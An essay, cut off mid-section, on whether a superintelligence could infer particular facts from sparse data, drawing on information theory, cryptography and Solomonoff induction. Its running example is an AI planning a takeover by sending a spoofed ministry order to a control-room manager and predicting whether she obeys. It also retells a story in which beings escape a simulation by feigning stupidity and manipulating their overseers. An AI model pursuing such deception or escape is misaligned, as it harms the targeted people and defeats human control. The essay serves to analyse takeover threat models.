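# Can a superintelligence infer local conditions from sparse data?

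## What is being claimed, and what is a local condition?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Much of the argument about how dangerous one would be depends on how much it could find out. Some writers on AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes control from humanity, hold that a superintelligence could reconstruct far more of the world from a little evidence than people can. Others reply that many facts about particular people, places and organisations have left no trace in any data, so no reasoner could work them out. Both claims can sound obviously right, partly because those who believe in powerful inference often argue from physics, while sceptics often argue from wars and elections.

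Suppose an AI in a data centre is working out a plan. One step needs the night manager of a regional electricity control room to cut power to a district because of a message that appears to come from her ministry. The order is in the proper form, but its content is very odd. To predict whether she will obey, the AI can read the statutes, the ministry's organisation chart, ten years of her emails, her personnel file and everything psychologists have published on obedience. From these it may get a good idea of how people in her position usually behave. But say her decision will depend on an unrecorded conversation in a car park last week, in which a colleague told her that the ministry had reprimanded him for following a similar order.

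What she will do is a local condition, meaning a fact about a particular person, place, organisation or moment that does not follow from general laws. Recorded data means whatever people or instruments have written, measured or stored in a form the reasoner can read. Many local conditions, such as her date of birth, are in recorded data and pose no special difficulty. The difficulty is with those that are not, such as the car-park conversation. Even if the laws of physics and the complete state of the world last month already settle how she will act, as a determinist might argue, that state consists of a vast number of particular facts, which the reasoner would still have to get from somewhere.

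### The strong claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made the strong claim in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). Humanity stands in for the AI. The average IQ on this Earth is 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star about every second, with a timing that makes sense only as seen from Earth. Each change is either up or down, so it carries at most one bit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, such as whether a hidden coin shows heads. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 signals, about a month and a half.

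Within hours, people notice that the signals fall into groups of 32, each made up of four groups of eight, and that the sequence approximately repeats after 16,384 signals. That suggests a grid with 512 cells to a row, perhaps a picture by creatures who see four primary colours. But the amount by which neighbouring cells differ is not the same along rows as down columns, which should not happen in a flat picture on a symmetrical grid. After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a field of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Every so often, someone shows the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the data, to test how well their models predict the remaining 224.

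Ten years later a new grid arrives, and from its first 128 bits the physicists can rule out the automaton theory and fit small movements in the five-dimensional space. The next grid, after another decade, supplies information about acceleration and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. Arthur Frost, who adapted the story for an animated video in 2024 with Yudkowsky reviewing the text, puts the total at about sixteen million bits (two megabytes, roughly one phone photograph) and forty years for practically the whole physics of another universe.

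In the rest of the story, humanity escapes. The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim tentacled beings who are running the human universe as a simulation. Humanity works out how they could have evolved, guesses at their psychology, pretends to be stupid, and talks its way onto their internet. There it reads their physics papers, designs molecular machines that assemble themselves, and tricks someone into mixing the ingredients. The escape takes three days in the aliens' time and half a billion years in the humans'.

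Speaking in his own voice, Yudkowsky says that Einstein was nowhere near "making efficient use of sensory data". He claims that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity by the third webcam frame of a falling apple. He grants that there is a limit to what a reasoner can learn from a finite amount of data, but objects when people assume that this limit is near human performance. He would even bet, though not at extreme odds, that a superintelligence would also fall far short of the limit.

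He and Nate Soares return to this theme in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Sometimes the data you already have is enough," they write, again using Einstein as the example. His theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so careful thinkers could accept it before anyone photographed the eclipse of 1919. Both writers concede that even a civilisation of brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for an experiment to finish, but they expect that constraint to be much weaker than intuition suggests.

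The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view while thinking about containment. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers trying to keep such a system harmless by giving it no sensors and only facts about one narrow subject, such as peptide chemistry. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter from the same year, summarises his conclusion that a strong AI may infer much from little apparent access to information. What a chemistry database includes and omits could reveal something about the state of human science, the available instruments, and the societies that built them. Even without a database, Bostrom suggests, the system might learn much by examining its own source code and circuitry, which reflect its designers' choices. It could perhaps even deduce likely properties of the world from almost nothing, by starting with a prior that favours simpler worlds and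 working out what kinds of planets, intelligent life and societies various laws of physics would produce.

Bostrom hedges these claims with "might" and "perhaps". He argues that nobody should rely on withholding information as the main safeguard. A serious possibility that an AI could infer the missing information is enough to support that argument, but not a prediction that it will succeed. The story is even weaker evidence, because its author decides which theory the next grid will confirm. When a reader in the comments asked for a proof of concept, the reply was that any AI able to pass such a test would already be either safely designed or fatal. That may be true, but it means the strong claim is supported only by a thought experiment and the example of Einstein.

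### The opposing claim

In its general form the opposing claim runs as follows. Particular facts do not follow from laws, so a reasoner has to get them from evidence, and for many particular facts there may be no evidence in any record the reasoner can reach. Intelligence improves the reading of evidence without adding to the stock of it. (The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related point in 1945 about what central planners could not know.)

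One of the clearest versions is a reader's comment beneath *That Alien Message*, which starts from Yudkowsky's own premise that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. The reader argued that footage of a falling rock could not reveal human psychology to an AI because of "uncorrelation", not a cap on information, since many kinds of aliens might have filmed the same rock. Another reader replied that the correlation is unlikely to be exactly zero, because the physics of the senders' world puts some constraint on the minds that could arise there. But that reader conceded that the AI would need more direct data, such as answers to its questions, before it knew people well enough to manipulate them. This exchange addresses the central question more directly than the story does. Sixteen million bits is enough for many purposes, but the control room case depends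 on how strongly any of the bits on file correlate with one woman's decision on one night.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee objects on different grounds in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of the 2025 book for the newsletter Understanding AI. He cites a passage where Yudkowsky and Soares write that evolution, if it ran again from a similar start, would produce something quite different from the peacock's tail, and that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Lee agrees, and thinks the same holds for living organisms, wars and elections, which would leave even a superintelligence dependent on slow experiments. He also thinks chess is a poor model for conflict between humans and machines, because chess players see the entire board, whereas a general before a battle does not know many of the things that will decide it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid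 Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, summarises a related argument that extra intelligence brings limited benefit past some point, because possibilities multiply and errors in any simplified model accumulate the further ahead one predicts.

Lee does not distinguish between two obstacles. The first is that a system may be too complicated to calculate forward, even for someone with excellent information about it. A better reasoner still gains something in that case, though each further gain is harder to achieve. The second is that the information may be missing, and then more calculation gains nothing. The night manager's conversation in the car park is an example of the second, since it was not complicated. Lee rightly offers his view about complexity as a suspicion, because the record of human forecasters is weak evidence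 about a mind far better than theirs. The objection from missing information applies however good the forecaster is, but it has to be made case by case, by showing that nothing on record bears on the fact in question.

### Why one attempt makes the difference

The disagreement about local conditions matters most for takeover scenarios in which the AI plans in advance and has only one attempt, unlike a scientist, who can try again after a wrong guess. In Yudkowsky's story, for example, the humans hide their intelligence because the aliens could switch off the simulation, and they finally act on plans their ancestors drew up ages before. An AI in the same position cannot test its plan on the real night manager, because if she reports a strange order to her superiors, the plan may be exposed.

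In that situation, small uncertainties compound quickly. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each depends on a different local condition, and the AI is 90% sure of each condition. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 99% confidence in each, the chance is about 90%. So a planner that must succeed at the first attempt needs either to know its local conditions very well or to have a plan that doesn't depend on them.

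Yudkowsky and Soares mean the latter when they suggest that a reasoner can take its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever of them is true. In the control-room case, the AI might approach three managers instead of one, or find a way to cut the power without involving a manager. This reply weakens the argument from the simple multiplication above. But any of the three managers might raise the alarm, and the true state of affairs still has to be among the ten guesses.

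### What a file can and cannot do

Three terms from probability theory make the dispute easier to state. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to the possibilities before seeing the evidence. Someone who lives where it rains one night in four, and who has not yet opened the curtains, has a prior of 25% for rain last night. A likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given possibility were true. A wet street is very probable after rain and improbable after a dry night, when only a cleaning lorry could explain it. The posterior is the set of probabilities after taking the evidence into account, so the person who sees a wet street now thinks rain much more probable than 25%. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each possibility's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

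Now apply it to the night manager, with invented numbers. Suppose that 80% of officials in comparable posts would obey an order of this kind, and take that as the prior. In her personnel file the AI finds a formal objection that she once lodged against a superior's instruction. Suppose such an objection turns up in the files of 10% of the officials who would obey and 40% of those who would refuse. Then

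P(obeys, given the objection) = (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.50.

Of a hundred such officials, 80 would obey and 20 would refuse, and eight in each group have an objection on file. She has one on file too, so she is as likely to obey as to refuse.

The evidence was relevant and the arithmetic is correct, but the AI is less sure of her than before it opened the file. A superintelligence that starts from the same prior and likelihoods also gets 50%, however fast it thinks. To do better, it needs better estimates or more evidence. It may well find both in the same archive, such as a pattern in her emails that no human analyst would notice, or a regularity across thousands of careers that separates stubborn objectors from those who are careful about procedure. Believers in the strong claim expect a lot of this kind of improvement.

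The residual is whatever remains unexplained in a particular case after all general patterns have been applied. For example, a bus might be eleven minutes late, with four minutes explained by the timetable and the usual Monday traffic. If the driver lost the other seven helping a passenger who had fallen, those seven minutes are the residual. A residual may still be on record, for example in footage from a camera on the bus. The sceptic's best cases are residuals that no record contains or reflects.

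### Three tasks

Inference from sparse data covers at least three tasks, and the evidence for success at one of them often does duty for the others.

The grids illustrate the task of finding general laws. A law holds everywhere, so almost any sample bears on it, and a wrong guess tends to fail on the next sample. Most of what Bostrom imagines a superintelligence deducing from first principles is also general (kinds of planets, minds and societies), and none of it concerns a named person.

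Matching clues to existing records is different because the particular fact is already on file, and the reasoner has to connect it with something else. If an anonymous complaint about the ministry uses the same odd phrases as the night manager's signed emails, an AI might conclude that she wrote it. A highly skilled reasoner can succeed with very slight clues, but only if there is a record to match them to.

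Learning unrecorded particulars means finding out things like what was said in the car-park conversation. The reasoner can look for indirect traces, such as a change in the tone of the manager's messages the next morning, or get new evidence by asking somebody or trying something. Even a chemist who knows every law of combustion cannot work out from those laws alone who left the stove on, so the chemist has to ask somebody.

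Yudkowsky's story includes this last task when the humans pick an alien to mix the vials. He gives it a sentence or two and does not explain how they knew that this individual would go along. By then the humans had more than a few grids to work from. They had talked with the aliens and had been reading their internet for what was, to the humans, a very long time.

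## How much can a fixed amount of data tell any reasoner?

Information theory is a branch of mathematics that sets limits on what any reasoner can infer. *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) introduces the subject with the physicist Léon Brillouin's description of information as something that reduces the number of possible answers to a problem, perhaps to one.

### Counting in bits

When the possible answers are equally likely, each bit of information halves the number remaining, so twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can separate about a million possibilities. More generally, an answer with probability p provides −log₂ p bits, so less likely answers provide more information. If the night manager in the control room has an 80% chance of obeying, learning that she obeyed provides 0.32 bits and learning that she refused provides 2.32. Weighting each by its probability gives an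 average of 0.72 bits. This average is the question's entropy, which measures how much information a reasoner lacks before learning the answer. For a question with two answers, entropy is highest, at one bit, when both are equally likely.

A yes-or-no observation yields at most one bit on average, though a surprising answer can yield more. One improbable email might reveal a great deal about somebody, but no planner can count on finding such an email, because a ten-bit answer occurs only about once in a thousand times and a twenty-bit answer about once in a million.

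Picking out one person among 8.3 billion takes log₂(8,300,000,000), or about 33 bits of information, little more than four characters of ordinary computer text. The digital-rights group EFF calculated 32.6 bits for the 6.625 billion people alive in 2007, so population growth since then has added only a third of a bit. Rarer facts provide more information. In EFF's examples, knowing that someone lives in a Beverly Hills postcode with 21,733 residents provides 18.2 bits, while knowing that they live in a Louisville, Kentucky, postcode with 452 residents provides 23.8, leaving fewer than nine to find.

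*Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* gives the 33-bit figure as a reason not to be surprised when researchers put names to anonymous records. The figure is a minimum that assumes clues never overlap, but many do, as when someone's city adds nothing once the postcode is known. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2024), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, found that a fitted statistical model strongly outperformed entropy-based rules of thumb at forecasting how many people a technique would identify correctly. And 33 bits are only enough to pick out the night manager from 8.3 billion people, so predicting what she will do on a given night takes further information.

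### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

A file can be very long and still bear hardly at all on the question at hand. Mutual information measures the part that does bear on it. For an unknown fact X and a record Y,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone has read Y. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two are independent.

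Before opening the night manager's personnel file, the AI thinks she has an 80% chance of obeying, so its uncertainty about her decision is 0.722 bits. There is a 16% chance that the file contains a formal objection, which would lower her chance of obeying to 50% and raise the uncertainty to 1 bit. There is an 84% chance that it contains no objection, which would raise her chance of obeying to 86% and lower the uncertainty to 0.592 bits. The average uncertainty after reading is 0.16 × 1 + 0.84 × 0.592 = 0.657 bits, so this item in the file provides an average of 0.722 − 0.657 = 0.065 bits about her decision. Finding an objection makes the AI less sure of her, as it did in the earlier calculation, but reading the file cannot make it less sure on average. The presence or absence of an objection has an entropy of 0.63 bits, but only about a tenth of that is information about what she will do.

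The data-processing inequality says what analysis can do with such a record. Let Z be anything that someone derives from Y without going back to the world, such as a summary, a forecast or a thousand-page psychological profile. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* prove it in two lines, by counting in two ways what Y and Z together reveal about X:

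I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The second term on the left is the information Z adds for someone who already has Y, which is zero because Z came from Y alone. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so dropping both terms leaves the inequality. Analyzing a record therefore cannot add information about the world that the record lacks.

The inequality limits a reasoner only relative to Y, which has to include everything about the world that the reasoner draws on. If the AI reads the personnel file in light of the whole literature on obedience, that literature is part of Y. The inequality also doesn't establish how much of the information any actual reader has extracted. One analyst may find information that was in a file all along but that a colleague missed.

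A stronger version of the inequality covers noise. Suppose that each time one person passes a yes-or-no fact to another, there is a 10% chance of getting it backwards. By a formula in the same MIT notes, at most (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 64%, of the information gets through each retelling, so at most 11% is left after five. According to the notes, this limit holds however cleverly anyone encodes the information at the start. An AI that learns of the car-park conversation from a fifth-hand rumour faces the same problem, and it cannot recover the lost information by reading the rumour more carefully.

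### A thousand officials

The same tools give an exact limit on predicting many people at once. Suppose each of 1,000 officials will either obey an order or refuse it, with even odds and independently of the others. A reasoner who knows nothing more lacks 1,000 bits of information about their decisions. Now suppose the records, which may run to gigabytes, carry only 100 bits of mutual information about the full list of decisions.

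After the reasoner has read everything, 900 bits are still missing, which is at least 0.9 per official on average. Next, let e be the share of officials about whom the reasoner guesses wrongly. Anyone who holds the list of guesses needs only one further thing to recover the true list, namely which guesses are wrong. For guesses with error rate e, that costs at most h(e) bits per official, where

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

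is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answers have probabilities e and 1 − e. Since the missing information is at least 0.9 bits per official, h(e) must be at least 0.9. That happens only when e is at least 0.316. Any reasoner, however intelligent, will on average be wrong about some 316 of the 1,000, or roughly 32%.

Engineers know this result as a limit on data compression. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) derives it as R(D) = H(p) − H(D). Here p is the frequency of one of the two answers, D is the error rate a user will tolerate, H is the same binary entropy, and R(D) is the smallest number of bits per answer that can achieve that error rate. Achieving it with fewer bits is impossible "no matter how clever the compression scheme".

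Some archives reach the limit exactly. Suppose each of the thousand officials' files contains a hint that is right 68.4% of the time, whichever answer it gives. Each hint carries 0.1 bits, and together they carry 100. A junior clerk who follows the hints is wrong about 31.6% of the officials, and a superintelligence with the same archive can do no better.

A different archive might also provide 100 bits, but as reliable statements of intent from 100 officials and nothing about the other 900. The reasoner would know 100 decisions for certain and have a 50% chance of guessing each of the rest, so it would make about 450 errors. An AI planning a takeover might still prefer this archive. Around 50 of the statements would come from officials who are going to obey, and a plan that can use any of them could rely on those 50 completely. With the weak hints, the AI can never be more than 68.4% sure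 of anybody, and its chance of correctly predicting ten particular officials is 0.684^10, about 2%. The value of 100 bits to a planner therefore depends a good deal on whether the plan needs particular people.

The lowest possible error also depends on the prior. Suppose the reasoner knows that 90% of the officials will obey. Guessing "obey" for everybody is wrong for 10% of them. The starting uncertainty is 1,000 × h(0.1), or 469 bits, and 100 bits from the records reduce it to 369. Solving h(e) = 0.369 gives e = 0.071, so the records can lower the error from 10% to about 7% at best. The table gives the lowest possible error for other amounts of information.

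| Bits in the records about 1,000 officials | Lowest error at even odds | Lowest error if 90% obey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 44% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 31.6% | 7.1% |
| 300 | 19% | 2.5% |

To cut its error rate from 10% to 7.1%, the AI would need evidence concentrated enough to pick out about 34 officials as likely refusers and be right about 93% of them. Weak evidence spread over everyone may not change a single guess. In the night manager's case, the AI should guess that she obeys if there is no objection in her file. If there is one, the odds are even, so guessing that she obeys is as good as guessing that she refuses. Its overall error rate is 20% with or without the file. The file still provides 0.065 bits of information, which could help the AI choose between her and another manager, but it doesn't make a forecast of her decision any more accurate.

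### How far below the limit people fall

Yudkowsky accepts bounds of this kind. In *That Alien Message*, he says that uncorrelated bits convey nothing, that one extra bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version. But he argues that the physicists in his story come nowhere near the limit, which he identifies with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of weighing every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. He compares this limit to the power output of a supernova, which is also bounded but far too great for a flame-retardant jumpsuit to protect against.

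He is right about many kinds of data. One webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, takes up 7.4 million bits. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the true content is much smaller, but even 1% of the total would be 74,000 bits. Choosing between a million equally likely theories takes only about 20. If the bits in the frame bear on the choice at all, the picture could support much more than a person gets from it.

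Redundant text also leaves room for better inference. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observes that English writers could omit the u after every q without losing information. The same redundancy lets readers restore a damaged page, and better readers can restore pages with more damage. Someone who shreds half a memo and assumes half its content is gone is making the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

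A less efficient reasoner can catch up by waiting for more data, if data of the same kind keep coming, as they do in physics. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias compared two reasoners who receive one observation a day. One eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses each time, and the other only a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first needs 30 days and the second 73, or about two and a half times as much data. (The comment gives 20 and 49, which are the right figures for a million hypotheses.) With the thousand officials, however, the data are fixed. A human analyst who found only 10 of the 100 bits would be wrong about at least 44% of the officials, and even a perfect reasoner would be wrong about 32%.

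The bound matters when a plan depends on many independent facts, because knowing one doesn't help to infer the others, and the data must therefore contain information about each. The example relied largely on the officials deciding independently. If they sit in 50 offices and everyone follows the head of the office, then 50 bits settle all 1,000 decisions, and an archive with 100 bits to spare could hold them. If they all follow one circular from the ministry, a single bit is enough. Real officials are somewhere in between. They share training, rules and gossip, which makes them partly predictable as a group, but they also have private reasons. A large number of officials is not enough to show that a superintelligence could not predict them. Someone who argues this has to show that the private reasons are numerous, that they affect the outcome and that they left little trace in the records.

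### What the data settle and what anyone can compute

All these limits assume a reasoner with unlimited computing power, an assumption that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) disputes. The paper mainly examines what an observer with limited computing power can learn. For such an observer, calculation can create usable information from data already in hand. For example, a pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a long string that looks random. For a reasoner with unlimited time, the string contains no more information than the seed and the program, but any other reasoner would see only noise and would learn a lot from being told the seed. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it only limits the information in the record, which a reasoner may be unable to extract.

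Codebreaking has the cleanest examples. A cipher turns a message into scrambled text by means of a secret key. Shannon, in a paper whose contents had first circulated in a confidential report of 1946, asked how much scrambled text an enemy with unlimited time would need before only one solution made sense. Most wrong keys turn the text into gibberish, and each extra letter exposes more of them. The number of letters at which just one sensible reading is likely to remain is the unicity distance, approximately

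H(K) / D,

where H(K) is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy of the language per letter. In a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, there are about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, and Shannon put the unicity distance at around 30 letters. With 15 letters, there are usually many plausible readings. With 50 there is essentially one.

A short sentence of encrypted English contains enough information to determine a 128-bit key, a length modern ciphers often use. If English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, a common estimate, then 128 / 3.2 = 40 letters are enough. Shannon's lower figure for the redundancy would make it 55. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) gives a formula for the number of false keys that still produce readable text after n letters, 2^(H(K) − nD) − 1, where H(K) is the key's entropy in bits and D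 is the redundancy per letter. With the 3.2-bit estimate, there are about 18 billion billion false keys after 20 letters and none after 40.

There are 2^128 possible keys, or 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need about eleven billion years to try them all. The unicity distance is the amount of text at which only one reasonable solution exists, whether or not anyone can find it, so Schneier warns against treating it as the amount a codebreaker needs.

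But a large number of keys does not make a cipher safe. Puzzle enthusiasts quickly solve substitution ciphers, which have 4 × 10^26 possible keys, by looking at which letters are common instead of searching through the keys. Nobody has proved that today's ciphers lack a similar shortcut, and if one exists, a superintelligence might well find it. No shortcut can break a cipher with what Shannon calls perfect secrecy, where the key is random, at least as long as the message and never reused. The scrambled text then has zero mutual information with the message, so every message of the right length remains exactly as probable as it was before the enemy intercepted anything. The car-park conversation is like a perfectly secret message if it left no traces, but like a message in an ordinary cipher if somebody's phone holds an encrypted recording of it.

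Searching a network for a hidden group raises the same problem without any deliberate secrecy. Wein (2025) surveys the standard version, called planted clique, in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*. The network has n points, and a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. Then k points are chosen at random and every pair among them is linked, which makes them a clique. The task is to identify those k points from the finished network alone. It is like searching a large city's call records for a group of conspirators who have all telephoned one another.

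Chance alone produces cliques of about 2 log₂ n points in a network of n points, or about 40 in a network of a million. A planted group slightly larger than this stands out in principle, because nothing else in the network is as big. Testing every possible set of that size would find it, but a million points contain about 10^192 sets of forty. Known methods whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n need a group of about √n points, which is 1,000 in this case.

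The reason is that a small group barely changes how many links its members have. An ordinary point in this network has about 500,000 links, give or take 500. Belonging to a hidden group of 1,000 adds roughly 500 more, which is as large as the normal variation and can be detected by pooling evidence from many points. Belonging to a group of forty adds only about 20, too few to distinguish from chance. The data are still enough to identify the smaller group, but only through the pattern of all its links together, and no one knows how to find that pattern without an enormous search.

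The figure of 1,000 is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it has been falling. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, report that a method from 2015 already finds groups of 0.61√n members, and they add one that finds groups of 0.33√n. In a network of a million points, these would be groups of 607 and 332 members, although the proofs concern n growing without limit. Smaller groups can be found with more computation. In a scheme from 1998, the searcher guesses a few members and looks only at the points connected to all of them, which shrinks the network much faster than the group. Halving the size of group that this scheme can find multiplies the running time by about n, here a million. Kunisky and Mao reduce that increase slightly.

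No one knows whether a fast method can find groups much smaller than √n. Wein describes proofs that a broad family of algorithms, those that amount to evaluating a low-degree polynomial, fails at those sizes. Counting the triangles in a network is one example. The family tends to include the best known techniques for problems of this type, so he thinks a fast method for much smaller groups would take a major breakthrough or may be impossible. He also warns against overconfidence in such conjectures. A superintelligence might therefore discover a fast way to find a group of 100 in a network of a million, since no theorem rules it out. No method would let it pick out a planted group of 20, because the network contains a great many groups of that size by chance and the planted one looks just like them.

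## What can prior knowledge add to sparse data?

A doctor who knows that measles is going round a school can diagnose it from a glance at a rash, but without that knowledge may need a blood test. Claims that a superintelligence could manage with very little data often depend on this kind of prior knowledge. In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the most ambitious account of what a prior can do.

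### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's problem was to predict the next symbol in a sequence, which can represent anything a reasoner observes. Arbital's introductory dialogue *Solomonoff induction* uses the example of everything a person has ever seen or heard, turned into bits. A hypothesis is a computer program that reads the sequence so far and gives a probability for each possible next symbol.

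The method gives every such program a prior weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one.) After each new symbol, Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to that symbol. The forecast for the next symbol is the average of all the programs' forecasts, using the updated weights.

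A simplicity prior gives more probability to possibilities with shorter descriptions. Suppose a street lamp has been on at midnight for twenty nights running, and consider just three programs, with invented lengths, where a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n. An "always on" program takes 10 bits. A "coin toss" program, which gives the lamp an even chance of being on each night, takes 12. A "twenty nights, then off" program takes 30. The coin-toss program's weight has halved every night, falling from 2^−12 to 2^−32. The other two predicted every night perfectly, so their weights are still 2^−10 and 2^−30. The forecast therefore gives a dark lamp tomorrow a chance of about one in a million. "Always on" and "twenty nights, then off" fit the observations equally well, so only the prior favours "always on".

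The method is attractive because its total expected error is limited. Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence and predicts each symbol with certainty. The average includes that program with weight 2^−K, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^−K. That probability halves each time the forecast gives only 50% to the symbol that comes next, so this can happen at most K times, however long the sequence runs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the general result that the total expected error over an endless sequence is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With w = 2^−K, the limit is K ln 2, or about 693 for a true program of 1,000 bits.

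If the true program involves chance, the theorem limits the gap between the forecast probabilities and the true ones. A reasoner who has learned that a coin is fair will still predict about half the tosses wrongly.

The theorem also does not specify when the errors occur. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the result as the main justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. An AI with one attempt at a takeover may have only a short sequence, and it could still be making the errors the theorem allows when it has to act. The Arbital dialogue argues that if a baby's innate wiring amounts to a 75-megabyte program, the baby can out-predict Solomonoff's method by at most 75 megabytes over a lifetime. The dialogue assumes that a person takes in about a megabit of visual information a second, so 75 megabytes would arrive in ten minutes. But 75 megabytes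 is 37 times as much data as all the grids in Yudkowsky's story, so the theorem does not guarantee that an ideal reasoner who started from nothing would have caught up with a baby after seeing them all.

The method has two serious defects. The first is that no computer can complete its average over all programs, because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. *The New AI* therefore calls the approach uncomputable, and the Arbital dialogue adds that it is much harder to approximate than perfect chess. A superintelligence would have to use some other method, and the theorem would not automatically apply to that method.

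The other defect is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that someone could design a language in which a very short program outputs an extremely complicated string. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the language is the only free choice in Solomonoff's definition, and that it changes the error bound only by a constant. The constant is at most about the length of a program that translates between the two languages. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, a hypothesis's prior weight can differ between the two languages by a factor of up to 2^10,000. This hardly matters over an endless sequence, but when the reasoner has only a few thousand bits of evidence, the choice of language can determine the answer.

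### Short laws and long lists

A simplicity prior helps greatly in finding laws, because laws are short. In the Arbital dialogue, the laws of physics take up a few kilobytes. That figure is a guess, but even if it is ten times too low, the laws would fit in a file smaller than a phone photograph.

Describing the Earth takes far more bits than describing the laws that govern it. The dialogue explains this with a library of all possible books. A very short program can print every book, but a program that prints only one must specify which, and that takes about as many bits as the book contains. Similarly, if every finite run of digits occurs somewhere in pi, as many mathematicians suspect, then so does *Hamlet* in numerical code, but the number giving its position would be about as long as the play. Bostrom suggests that an AI might work through the simplest possible worlds. It might learn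 what kinds of societies are common, but for the same reason it would still need a great many bits to find ours among them.

The decisions of the thousand officials, who each obey or refuse independently at even odds, can be written as a string of 1,000 bits. Some lists have a short description, such as "everybody obeys", but most don't. Fewer than one list in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself, because there are too few short descriptions. The true list is therefore almost certainly one to which the prior assigns a probability similar to that of an enormous number of others. Once the reasoner has seen 500 decisions, they have ruled out nearly every simple pattern, and the forecast for the next official is close to 50%. Solomonoff's theorem still holds, but it allows a total error of about 1,000 bits, which is enough for the forecast to be no better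 than a coin toss for every official.

If 80% of officials obey, the reasoner soon learns that rate, because a rate has a short description. Laplace's rule of succession is one way to estimate it. After M people have obeyed and N have refused, the rule gives the next person a (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) chance of obeying. If 80 have obeyed and 20 have refused, that is 81/102, or about 79%. Data on more officials would bring the estimate closer to 80%, but if the reasoner knows nothing else about the night manager, its estimate for her will stay near 80% too.

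Human behavior can have a short description, as when a staff always follows the head of its office, while many facts about the physical world can only be listed one by one. Astronomers understood gravity very well by 1959, but nobody could map the craters on the far side of the Moon until a Soviet probe photographed it that year.

### Bridge rules

Even a complete set of laws is not enough to predict what a camera will record. A program that predicts the recording also needs instructions that pick out the camera within the world the laws describe and specify how the camera turns light into numbers. People who discuss Solomonoff induction call these instructions bridge rules.

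In an online argument about Yudkowsky's falling apple, one participant argued that the bridge rules would take up most of the program. To infer Newton's law of gravity, the reasoner must also conclude that there is a camera on a roughly Earth-sized planet with apples. A simplicity prior penalises each bit of this description as heavily as a bit of physics. The participant therefore expected an ideal reasoner to prefer laws more complicated than Newton's if they came with simpler bridge rules.

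Another participant accepted the point but thought a gigabyte of video might still be enough, guessing that a fundamental theory of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte and the bridge rules into perhaps a megabyte. Neither participant had measured anything, but even on the more optimistic guess, the bridge rules would be about a thousand times as long as the laws.

The guess also suggests that three webcam frames would be too little footage. Under a simplicity prior, a hypothesis does well only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to state. A megabyte of bridge rules takes eight million bits to state, while three frames have only 222,000 bits of real content, if each has 74,000 as in the earlier estimate. A program that lists that content would be far shorter than one with the bridge rules, so the ideal reasoner would favour the list, which predicts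 nothing about the next frame. With a gigabyte of footage, the bridge rules could save more bits than they take to state.

A real superintelligence would probably start with prior knowledge. If it had read what people have written about cameras, planets and apples, it would already have most of the bridge rules needed to interpret a falling apple, and it might then infer a lot from a few frames. It would still not know what nobody had written down, such as which of a thousand similar control rooms it was looking at.

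### How much a realistic prior is worth

Statisticians face a version of this problem when a national survey reaches only a handful of people in each town but they need a figure for every town. Small-area estimation methods produce those figures by combining the few local answers with what is known about towns in general.

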